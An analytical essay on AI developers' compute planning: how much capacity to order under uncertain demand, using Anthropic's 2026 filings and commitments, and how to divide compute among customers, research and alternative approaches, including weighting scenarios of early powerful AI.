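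Anthropic's margins were much better than three to one in the first half of 2026, when it spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. That implies a ratio of about 0.82, high enough to justify the last piece. But a company that is short of chips has less need to cut prices, and Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives ahead of the revenue. Using these margins to justify a huge order would mean assuming that the order won't reduce them.

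Unlike unsold newspapers, chips that sit idle this year may be used next year, which lowers the cost of ordering too many if demand arrives late. If demand never comes, the developer may pay for five years of idle chips.

A shortage can also cost less than the simple rule assumes. If the developer can always rent extra capacity at twice the normal price, a shortage costs it only the extra dollar, so *Cu* falls to 1 and the ratio falls to a half. The answer here is still fivefold growth, but the developer would order less if demand were spread over a smooth range. Relying on such rentals would be risky, though, because many developers may need spare chips at the same time.

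### Research compute and the risk of bankruptcy

The developer also needs compute for research. Suppose, as in Amodei's model, that it plans to spend as much on research as on serving customers. The table shows what it would earn or lose in the first year, before wages and other costs.

| Order sized for | Compute bill | If demand doubles | If it grows fivefold | If it grows tenfold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
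| Twofold growth | $13.3 billion | +6.7 | +6.7 | +6.7 | +6.7 |
| Fivefold growth | $33.3 billion | −13.3 | +16.7 | +16.7 | +10.7 |
| Tenfold growth | $66.7 billion | −46.7 | −16.7 | +33.3 | −7.7 |

Chips without customers still have some value because they can do research, although research makes the largest order look much worse when only cash is counted. In the newsvendor calculation, if each dollar of idle chips yields research worth just 15 cents, *Co* falls to 0.85 and the ratio rises above 0.7. The developer should then order serving capacity for tenfold growth.

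Much of Patel's objection depends on this number. If AI could do the research itself, spare chips might be worth far more than 15 cents on the dollar, perhaps more than customers would have paid for them. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns, and that once a company spends $50 billion a year on it, the next dollar achieves much less. How to divide the chips a developer already has is a separate problem, but the developer needs some estimate of what spare chips are worth to decide how many to order.

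However, the developer can't pay this year's bills with research results. Suppose it has $15 billion in cash and credit. Ordering enough capacity for tenfold growth would bankrupt it if demand grew only twofold or fivefold, and the combined chance of those outcomes is 70%. If it ordered enough for fivefold growth and demand grew twofold, it would finish the first year with $1.7 billion left, but it would go bankrupt in the second year if revenue stayed at $20 billion.

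A solvency limit rules out compute orders that could bankrupt the developer. To last *n* years with revenue stuck at $20 billion a year, the developer can spend at most $20 billion + ($15 billion / *n*) a year on compute.

| Years it must survive without further growth | Largest yearly bill | Growth it can serve, with half for research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.0 billion | 5.3-fold |
| 2 | $27.5 billion | 4.1-fold |
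| 5 | $23.0 billion | 3.5-fold |

A developer that can leave its contracts after a year can order enough capacity for fivefold growth, while one bound for five years should order for at most about three-and-a-half-fold growth. It could order more for customers if it planned less research, but it would then be short of research compute in a good year. It can also exceed the limit if it accepts a small chance of bankruptcy, as most companies do to some extent.

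### What happened to Anthropic in 2026

In February, Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow a little during the year. Instead, revenue in the first half was 14 times its level a year earlier. Growth then slowed, as figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) show. Rijo draws on the amended IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November.

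| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic did not have enough chips for this growth. According to its prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, demand consistently exceeded the compute it had. Anthropic had ordered most of that compute 12 to 18 months earlier, so the supply could not rise when sales did. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 early in 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That fits Amodei's view that developers make a profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it.

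The third quarter fits it less well. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than comparable compute on long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure at 58% of the quarter's revenue, or about $9.8 billion, so roughly half of that spending was on short-term capacity. A developer can evidently lose money by ordering too little compute in advance if it then buys the rest at a high price.

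The reason growth slowed is less clear. Price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's increase by only about $600 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its other products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz instead attributes the slowdown to a period when rivals' models had caught up, and expects growth to recover with newer models.

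A company that has sold out of computing capacity cannot easily tell whether a shortage of chips or weak demand is limiting its sales, because its sales figures don't include what customers would have bought if more capacity had been available. Anthropic added a great deal of compute in the third quarter, which is some evidence that demand had weakened, but some of that compute may have gone to research.

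Even at the slower rate, another 47% growth in the fourth quarter would bring revenue to an annual rate of almost $100 billion, about ten times the rate at the start of the year. A further year of growth at 47% a quarter would multiply that by about 4.6, to roughly $460 billion by the end of 2027. This is less than half of the $1 trillion in Amodei's example, so his caution looks sensible so far. The 2026 shortage doesn't show whether he was too cautious in February, because it resulted from orders placed in 2024 and 2025, while the compute he was choosing in February is due to arrive in 2027.

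### Anthropic's fixed and conditional commitments

Anthropic's purchase commitments grew with its revenue. Tom's Hardware puts its minimum commitments, excluding equipment leases, at about $55 billion at the end of 2025 and $265.6 billion six months later. Both were between five and six times its annualized revenue at the time.

In September, Reuters reported from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). About 80% of that was either impossible to cancel or take-or-pay, meaning payable regardless of use. The November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, and another amendment eight days later raised it to $900.9 billion.

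Anthropic signed more deals in between. The maximum value of its agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. But the later total also covers more suppliers and runs to 2045, so Observer rightly calls a direct comparison imprecise. The later total also includes leases that have not yet begun. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the prospectus's table of contractual obligations adds up to only about $320 billion.

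The terms of these commitments matter more to a planner than their total. EconoTimes reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in agreements that Anthropic or its supplier can end, or that depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining 76%, about $680 billion, has no such termination rights or conditions. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments because the contracts don't set a fixed amount.

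The table lists the main contracts as Tom's Hardware describes them, with Rijo's newer figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from each delivery | Only on a default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
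| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract or does not deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | If Nscale delivers late or performs badly |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda cannot secure a site in time |

According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, if Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay Amazon the difference. Using fewer chips would therefore save Anthropic money only if its spending would otherwise exceed that minimum.

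Anthropic could not meet its commitments from revenue alone if revenue stopped growing. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. At the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, revenue would total about $288 billion by the end of 2030, about $163 billion less than Anthropic owed.

Anthropic's reserves and its proceeds from the November share sales total about $231 billion, which covers the gap. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the share sales raised over $107 billion, though some of that went to existing shareholders. Observer puts the amount Anthropic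 itself received at about $85 billion, based on a lower price than investors eventually paid.

Partner fees and marketing would use up another $55 billion at early-2026 rates, however, leaving about $13 billion for more than four years of wages and everything else. So if revenue merely stopped growing, Anthropic would probably have to end some contracts, borrow or raise more money before 2031. Leaving the SpaceXAI deal in 2027 would save it tens of billions of dollars. If revenue halved, the gap would be about $307 billion before any other costs, more than all its reserves. These rough sums suggest that Anthropic could withstand a few years of flat revenue but has little protection against a collapse.

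### How OpenAI and Google carry the same risk

OpenAI's revenue was also barely enough to cover its compute. Amodei estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost $19 billion to $29 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of about $20 billion.

CNA describes Stargate, OpenAI's largest building plan, as a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Sharing the cost reduces what OpenAI itself could lose, but it makes the plan depend on three other companies' willingness to keep paying. The total is close to Anthropic's $518 billion, but Anthropic alone owes most of that amount to its suppliers.

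OpenAI also has fewer ways to raise money quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, it filed confidentially for its own share sale, but Sam Altman said the sale would not happen in 2026.

Google can use its advertising profits to pay for chips through a bad year in AI, so the solvency limit that constrains Anthropic hardly affects it. Google was also one of two non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, according to Understanding AI.

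Google's spare chips are also worth more, because it can use them for its search engine, YouTube or its cloud customers. Suppose it recovers 60 cents of every dollar spent on spare chips. In the newsvendor calculation, *Co* is then 0.4 and the ratio is 0.83. Even if Google is no more optimistic about AI than a company with no other use for the chips, it should order for tenfold growth while that company should order for fivefold.

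Some of Google's risk falls on Anthropic. Under the take-or-pay contract, Anthropic must pay Google a minimum even if Anthropic's customers disappear, so that payment is secure unless Anthropic fails. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so if Anthropic collapsed, Google would lose both a customer and part of its investment. In a general stall, Google's other cloud customers might want fewer chips too, and the 60 cents could turn out to be 20.

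### What the right to change course is worth

A developer can use the newsvendor example to value an option to buy capacity later. In that example, the last piece of capacity could serve another $50 billion of revenue, but it cost $16.7 billion and lost $1.7 billion on average. Suppose a supplier agrees to hold that piece until demand is known and then sell it at the same price. The developer would buy it only after tenfold growth, which has a probability of 0.3, and would then gain $33.3 billion. The option is therefore worth $10 billion.

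But the supplier has to build the capacity in advance. If it has no other customer, it loses $16.7 billion whenever the developer declines the capacity. Its average loss is then $11.7 billion, which is more than the $10 billion the developer should be willing to pay, so no fee would suit both. If the supplier could rent the chips to someone else for 60% of the price, its average loss would be only $4.7 billion, and any fee between $4.7 billion and $10 billion would leave both better off. A developer can therefore afford flexibility mainly for equipment that other customers want.

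Anthropic's contracts fit this pattern fairly well. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Nvidia capacity is the easiest to leave, apart from the part supplied by Microsoft. UA.News cites an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA who considers Google's specialised chips (TPUs) harder to rent out because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic's TPU contracts are also among its most rigid.

The SpaceXAI contract is the clearest case of an option. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the first version in May, at $1.25 billion a month. The price is now about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so leaving with 90 days' notice would cost Anthropic a little over $9 billion, far less than staying until 2029. But SpaceX can give notice too, and would be most tempted to if chips were scarce or it wanted them for its own models, which is when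 Anthropic would need them most. A developer can count on such a contract to protect it from having too much compute, but not from having too little.

The same deal shows resale from the seller's side. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes using its Colossus data centres both for its Grok models and for outside customers such as Anthropic. A developer that has bought too much capacity can recover some of the cost by selling the excess to a rival that has bought too little. This works well when one company has misjudged its own sales, but in an industry-wide stall every developer would be trying to sell at once.

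A staged contract hedges against a stall only if the developer can decline later stages after seeing its own sales. Anthropic seems to have few such options outside the SpaceXAI deal. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered, and most of the Lambda deal lapses if Lambda cannot find a site. Those terms protect Anthropic if a supplier fails, but if Nscale and Lambda deliver on time, Anthropic must pay even if its customers have left.

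Using several suppliers also protects mainly against supply problems. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic spent years building software that can move work between four families of chips. Anthropic needs this protection because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it as well as supply it, and could put their own needs first. It has also begun leasing dedicated data centres through other partners, which makes it less dependent on those three. But the leases run for five years and total $125.2 billion in rent, so they reduce its flexibility.

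Financing can make a stall worse. Under a deal described by UA.News, Anthropic can pay rent to Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a form of debt that the holder can turn into shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, it rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at a 15% discount. Anthropic can therefore still borrow in a bad year, but borrowing becomes more expensive when it has less revenue to pay for it. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes Anthropic will earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow more. It would be safer to arrange such loans before sales weaken.

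A developer can also reduce the mismatch by getting firmer commitments from its customers. This matters for Anthropic because, as Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Those contracts would keep bringing in revenue during a stall, when reselling capacity and borrowing more would be hardest, but there are not yet many of them. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or roughly eight weeks of sales at its third-quarter rate.

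## How should computing capacity be split between customers, training and research?

A developer can reassign chips long after ordering them, so changing the split is one of its quickest ways to respond when sales or research don't go as planned.

### Amodei's half-research model

In the simplified model that Amodei gave Patel, a developer spends $100 billion on compute, half for research and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion. That leaves $50 billion before wages and other costs. Amodei called the numbers stylised and said Anthropic's target was not exactly half.

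The developer chooses its total computing capacity in advance and plans how to split it, but customer demand largely determines the actual split. If demand is lower than expected, profit falls and the spare chips go to research, while higher demand raises profit and leaves fewer chips for research.

| Serving capacity that customers fill | Revenue | Left for research | Profit before other costs |
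|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | +$110 billion |

Profit is a poor measure of an AI developer's health. The developer in the bottom row looks healthy by that measure, but it has cut research by 40% and may have a worse model to sell next year. Patel suggested that a developer that stopped training new models would be profitable for about two months, until it no longer had the best model. Amodei agreed that no developer can keep relying on its current models. A developer also can't put all its compute into training, because without revenue it couldn't raise money or contract for the next year's compute.

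### What diminishing returns do and don't show

Those limits rule out only the extremes. Amodei narrows the range with the claim that research returns grow with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling yields roughly the same improvement. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion is only a 1.4-fold increase, and he thinks the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

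Suppose research is worth *a* × ln(*R*) billion dollars, where *R* is research spending in billions of dollars, and each dollar of compute moved to customers brings in $3 of revenue. Another dollar of research is then worth *a*/*R*, and the split is best when this equals 3, so *R* = *a*/3. Giving research half of a $100 billion compute budget is therefore right if *a* is 150. At that value, doubling research compute is worth 150 × ln 2, or about $104 billion.

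| Share of compute for research | Result compared with an even split |
|---|---|
| 5% | −$210 billion |
| 10% | −$121 billion |
| 30% | −$17 billion |
| 40% | −$3 billion |
| 60% | −$3 billion |
| 70% | −$10 billion |
| 90% | −$32 billion |

Being ten percentage points off makes very little difference, so managers needn't spend long deciding between 45% and 55%. Giving research too little capacity is much worse than giving customers too little, at least if customers would buy everything the developer could serve, as the table assumes.

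But even with logarithmic returns, half is the best share for research only if a doubling is worth $104 billion, and Patel's objection applies to that assumption. He argued that if AI progress is fast and more compute makes it faster, a developer should put more than half into research and forgo the profit. When Amodei appealed to diminishing returns, Patel replied that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high". In the formula, the best research share rises to 70% if a doubling is worth $146 billion. At $208 billion it reaches 100%, and only the need for revenue keeps the developer from putting all its compute into research.

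Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also finds that a developer should split its compute roughly equally, in this case between training models and running them, if it can trade one for the other freely. Some trade is often possible, because a developer can get equally good answers by training a model more heavily or by letting it use more compute on each answer. Sam Altman had put OpenAI's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took around three times as much compute to process, so training was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens. The calculation leaves out experiments, so it does not support giving research as a whole only half of the compute.

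### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Its cost of revenue, mainly inference for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Anthropic did not disclose how it split its compute, but Tom's Hardware calculated from these figures that serving paying customers took at most 27%. It also estimated that free use of Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the staff's own use of Claude.

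Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research compute cost $2 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. They also probably left out Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

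| Developer and period | Research and training | Customers, including free users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% | Filing and Tom's Hardware's estimates |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% | Filing and Tom's Hardware's estimates |

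The two companies moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's research spending still grew in 2025, to about $9 billion by Epoch AI's projection, but the cost of serving about a billion users grew faster. The table omits Google DeepMind because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

Anthropic's figures fit Amodei's model poorly. In the model, when customers want more computing capacity than a company can supply, less is left for research. Anthropic's customers did want more than it could supply, but its spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Revenue grew 14-fold, so each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80, up from $1.14. If Anthropic could have sold more capacity on similar terms, it was acting as though another dollar spent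 on research was worth several dollars of sales.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz offers a possible reason. He reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A more mundane explanation is that staff used Claude much more, which counts here as research even when they use it for ordinary office work. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decides the split, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

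Comparing shares can also mislead, because rivals compete on the amounts they spend. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half went to research, that would be $25 billion, around twice Anthropic's first-half rate of research spending, even though Anthropic devoted a larger share to research. Anthropic's compute bill has grown sharply since then, so the first-half split may already be out of date.

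### One shared pool as a hedge

Suppose Amodei's developer had bought separate chips for customers and for research, $50 billion of each. If customers used only $30 billion worth of their chips, the other $20 billion worth would sit idle. In a shared pool, researchers could use those idle chips. By the formula above, the extra research would be worth about $50 billion, though the developer would not receive that value as cash.

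A shared pool helps less when demand is unexpectedly high. Moving $20 billion of compute from research to customers would bring in $60 billion of revenue but sacrifice research worth about $77 billion. A developer would make that trade if it badly needed the cash. Otherwise, it might prefer to rent more chips, even at a high price.

The hedge works only if the chips can do both training and inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through each step together, and the fast ones wait for the slow ones. If a tenth of the chips run at half speed and the engineers don't give them less work, the whole cluster runs at half speed. Slow chips are less of a problem for inference because small groups of chips can answer separate requests. For example, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre mixes several generations of chip. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI moved its main training to the more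 uniform Colossus 2, and Anthropic took over Colossus 1 for inference. A developer that counted Colossus 1 as spare training capacity would have overestimated how easily it could switch chips from inference to training.

Anthropic presents its use of several chip families as an advantage because it can run each job on the hardware that suits it best. This saves money while the mix of jobs stays the same, but if that mix changes suddenly, some jobs end up on less suitable chips.

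Customer contracts also reduce flexibility. A business that commits to minimum payments for several years will probably want guaranteed service in return, and the developer then can't move the chips providing that service to a training run. Firmer contracts make revenue safer if AI progress stalls, but they leave less computing capacity free to move to research if research suddenly becomes more valuable.

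The pool also fails when every use grows at once. Suppose customers and researchers each need 50 units of compute, give or take 20. If one group's needs rise whenever the other's fall, the total stays close to 100. The total varies by about 28 units if the two are unrelated (the square root of 20² + 20²), and by 40 if they rise and fall together. They may well rise together in AI, since a much better model attracts customers and gives the developer's own staff more reason to use it.

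Something like this happened to Anthropic in 2026. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* quotes Amodei as saying that "80-times growth" was too hard to handle and that he hoped it would not continue. Research was expanding at the same time, so the company had little spare computing capacity to reallocate and turned to short-term rentals. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of those rentals. Anthropic plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available, but The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the company as expecting to use even more short-term rentals in the near term.

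### How the best split differs between scenarios

The formula shows roughly how far the split should move. This example keeps the $100 billion compute bill and the $3 of revenue per serving dollar, but varies the value of doubling research compute by scenario. The values below are invented, except the middle one, which reproduces Amodei's even split.

| Scenario | Value of doubling research compute | Best share for research | What gains most |
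|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | $50 billion | 24% | Serving customers; new architectures |
| Compounding gains | $104 billion | 50% | Experiments |
| Self-improvement | $150 billion | 72% | AI researchers and their experiments |

If progress stalls, training larger versions of the same models brings little improvement, so a developer should move chips to serving customers, look for cheaper ways to serve them, and direct more of the remaining research budget to new architectures. Efficiency research effectively adds capacity, because if a new model needs 40% less compute per task, the same chips can complete about 1.7 times as many tasks. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, although part of that came from a price cut.

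If gains from AI compound, AI produces code and ideas faster than the developer can test them, and experiments become the bottleneck. The final training run can use less compute even as research as a whole uses more. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but probably used more on its development as a whole, including experiments. A developer that reserved most of its research chips for one very large run would have too few left to test the code and ideas that AI produces.

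Self-improvement makes it more valuable to give compute to AI researchers, but running them may take only a small share. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company that had automated its research would spend only 5–10% of its compute on running the AI researchers. Their experiments would take 35% and artificial training data 20%, with about a fifth each for training runs and customers. The forecast was made for a story and no company has tested it yet, but it is plausible, because a thousand AI researchers working without rest would soon need compute for many experiments.

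Such a split is hard to pay for. If the developer spent a fifth of its $100 billion compute budget on serving customers and earned $3 for each of those dollars, it would take in $60 billion and need investors or savings to cover the other $40 billion. At the $6.80 per dollar that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, the same fifth would bring in about $137 billion. A developer with high margins can therefore afford to shift much more of its compute to research than one that barely covers its costs.

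If the developer had to fix one split before knowing the scenario, it would give research about 51% of its computing capacity, based on the probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Compared with the best split for each scenario, keeping to 51% would cost it $27 billion a year in a stall and $11 billion under self-improvement. Being able to change the split later is therefore worth about $9 billion a year on average. Most of that value comes from the stall and depends on customers wanting about $80 billion more of AI. If a stall also capped revenue at $150 billion, the average value would fall to about $4 billion a year.

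### Reserving something for other approaches

The main approach today is to train a very large Transformer on a vast amount of data and then train it further with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on many kinds of task. A developer has to decide how much computing capacity to devote to other methods in case this one isn't enough. It can reassign chips quickly, but it can't put them to use on a new research method that no one at the company understands.

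Patel put a skeptical argument to Amodei, paraphrasing the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. A system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. On this view, the need for that training suggests that developers are scaling up the wrong thing.

Amodei accepted part of this. He called it a puzzle that models train on trillions of words when people hear far fewer, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. Since 2017 he has held that clever new methods matter little compared with compute, plentiful and varied data, long training and a goal that works at any scale. Language models began to generalise once developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, and he expects reinforcement learning to do the same as its tasks become more varied. Test scores have so far risen steadily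 with more of this training, which is decent evidence that the method still works, but we can't tell from the scores when it will stop working.

Amodei still leaves a 10% chance that a "country of geniuses" won't arrive within ten years. He attributes about half of that to shocks such as a war over Taiwan, and the other half to AI failing to master work that is hard to check, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery. That second 5% is the closest he comes to estimating the chance that the main approach falls short.

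As a rough rule, the developer should divide its research compute between its main approach and the alternatives in proportion to the chance that each turns out to be the one that matters. This assumes that both have logarithmic returns and that success is worth the same in either. On Amodei's odds, the alternatives would get at most about 5%. For the illustrative developer, suppose that half of the 0.2 probability of a stall comes from the limits of the main approach and the rest from shortages or outside shocks, and that its own team has a one-in-three chance of picking the right replacement. The weights are then 0.9 for the main approach and 0.033 for the alternatives, so the alternatives would get a little under 4%, or about $1.8 billion of a $50 billion research compute budget.

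A developer that found a replacement during a stall might have it to itself for a while, because nearly all its rivals had bet on the same approach. That possibility is a reason to spend more on the search, but the ease of copying is a reason to spend less. Epoch AI points out that if most of a model's cost lies in exploration, a competitor that learns what worked can reproduce it for a fraction of the price. Patel observed that few technologies spread as fast as new AI methods. A developer could reasonably let others do much of the searching if it kept enough specialists to recognise a good result and copy it quickly. This plan would fail if the discoverer kept the method secret, which seems more likely the more valuable the method is.

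The published splits don't show how much developers spend on basic research. Epoch AI's breakdown groups it with scaling experiments and synthetic data.

The rule also assumes that every extra dollar helps a little, but a new architecture may look useless until someone tries it at a reasonable size. For a company with $1 billion of research compute, 4% is $40 million, which might pay for many small tests but no convincing large one. A company with $1.8 billion could give ten teams $20 million each and reserve the other $1.6 billion for whichever idea still worked at a larger scale. The main research programme could use the reserved chips until then, if its managers agreed beforehand to give them up.

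## Should scenarios in which powerful AI arrives soon get extra weight?

Dividing a research budget among approaches in proportion to the chance that each will matter makes sense only if success is worth the same in every case. The same is true of dividing a budget among scenarios. A developer that gives the self-improvement scenario a probability of 0.3 might want to spend more than 30% of its preparation budget on it if a dollar or a researcher could make more difference there than in a scenario where progress stalls.

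*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, uses "leverage" to mean the expected effect of an effort if a given scenario comes true. A scenario's share of the budget should depend on both its probability and its leverage.

### The logarithmic rule

Suppose that spending *x* on scenario *s* is worth *w* × ln(*x*) if that scenario arrives and nothing otherwise, where the weight *w* reflects how much is at stake and how much the developer can change. If the scenario has probability *p*, one more dollar adds *p* × *w*/*x* on average. The best split makes this amount equal for all scenarios, because otherwise the developer would gain by moving money from a scenario where it is lower to one where it is higher. Each scenario's share of the budget should therefore be proportional to *p* × *w*.

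| Scenario | Probability | Weight | Product | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Compounding gains | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 42% |
| Self-improvement | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 50% |

The weights in the table are invented. With equal weights, the shares would match the probabilities. If the table's weights are right, a developer that ignores them and splits its money 20/50/30 does as badly as if it lost 10% of its budget. Nearly ignoring a scenario is much worse. Spending only 5% on self-improvement would be as bad as losing more than half the budget, even if the developer divided the rest perfectly.

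Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that the logarithmic rule suits problems of unknown difficulty. If a solution is equally likely to cost about $1 million, $10 million or $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same chance of success. The rule fails when much of the cost is known. If part of a task will predictably cost 1,000 units, the task can't succeed on less, as the Global Priorities Project explains. A developer should fund that kind of protection fully or not at all, because half the money may achieve nothing.

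### Work that helps in several scenarios

Many preparations help in more than one scenario. Good records of what AI agents do, for example, would be useful in all three. Other preparations, such as a plan for the week in which AI takes over research, would be useful mainly in one.

Suppose a dollar of shared work does as much good in each of the three scenarios as *c* dollars of work specialised for that scenario. When specialised spending is divided in the best way, the last dollar spent on each scenario is worth the same, so a dollar of shared work is worth 3*c* times as much as another dollar of specialised work. The developer should therefore fund some shared work if *c* is more than a third.

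| Value of a shared dollar in each scenario | Shared work | Stall only | Compounding gains only | Self-improvement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 cents | 0% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 40 cents | 42% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 50 cents or more | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the weights no longer affect the budget, so managers who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive can still agree on what to buy. In practice, shared work will rarely help equally in every scenario, but the weights' effect shrinks quickly enough from the top row to the bottom that a developer should look for shared work before debating the weights.

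A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by Toby Ord, argues that work aimed at early arrival would still be fairly useful if powerful AI arrived later, and that the reverse is less true. Suppose a dollar aimed at self-improvement did a quarter as much good in the other two scenarios, while money aimed at those scenarios did no good under self-improvement. The best share of the budget for self-improvement would then rise from 50% to 78%. That would be less of a gamble than it sounds, because some of the money would still help if self-improvement never came.

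The longer powerful AI takes to arrive, the less of this work tends to remain useful. Cook and Corlouer guess in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) that only 1% to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. Most of it would probably still be useful after two or three years.

### Why early arrival might deserve more

One argument for giving extra weight to scenarios in which powerful AI arrives soon is that fewer people are preparing for them. Returns diminish as anyone spends more on a scenario, so the logarithmic rule gives the best total across all organisations, not the best amount for one developer. Suppose the developer has $100 million, and other organisations already spend $30 million on preparing for a stall, $60 million on compounding gains and $10 million on self-improvement. With the weights above, the developer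 should spend nothing on the stall, about $17 million on compounding gains and $83 million on self-improvement. This split already accounts for how little others spend on self-improvement, so the developer should not also raise that scenario's weight for being neglected.

Cotton-Barratt estimated how strong this effect might be for AI safety. He compared work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at the following five decades, by multiplying three ratios:

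- how likely early arrival is compared with later arrival (0.22)
- how relevant today's work would be in the early case compared with the later one (1.5)
- how much work the later problem would receive in total compared with the early one (10)

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. The ratios are median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked.

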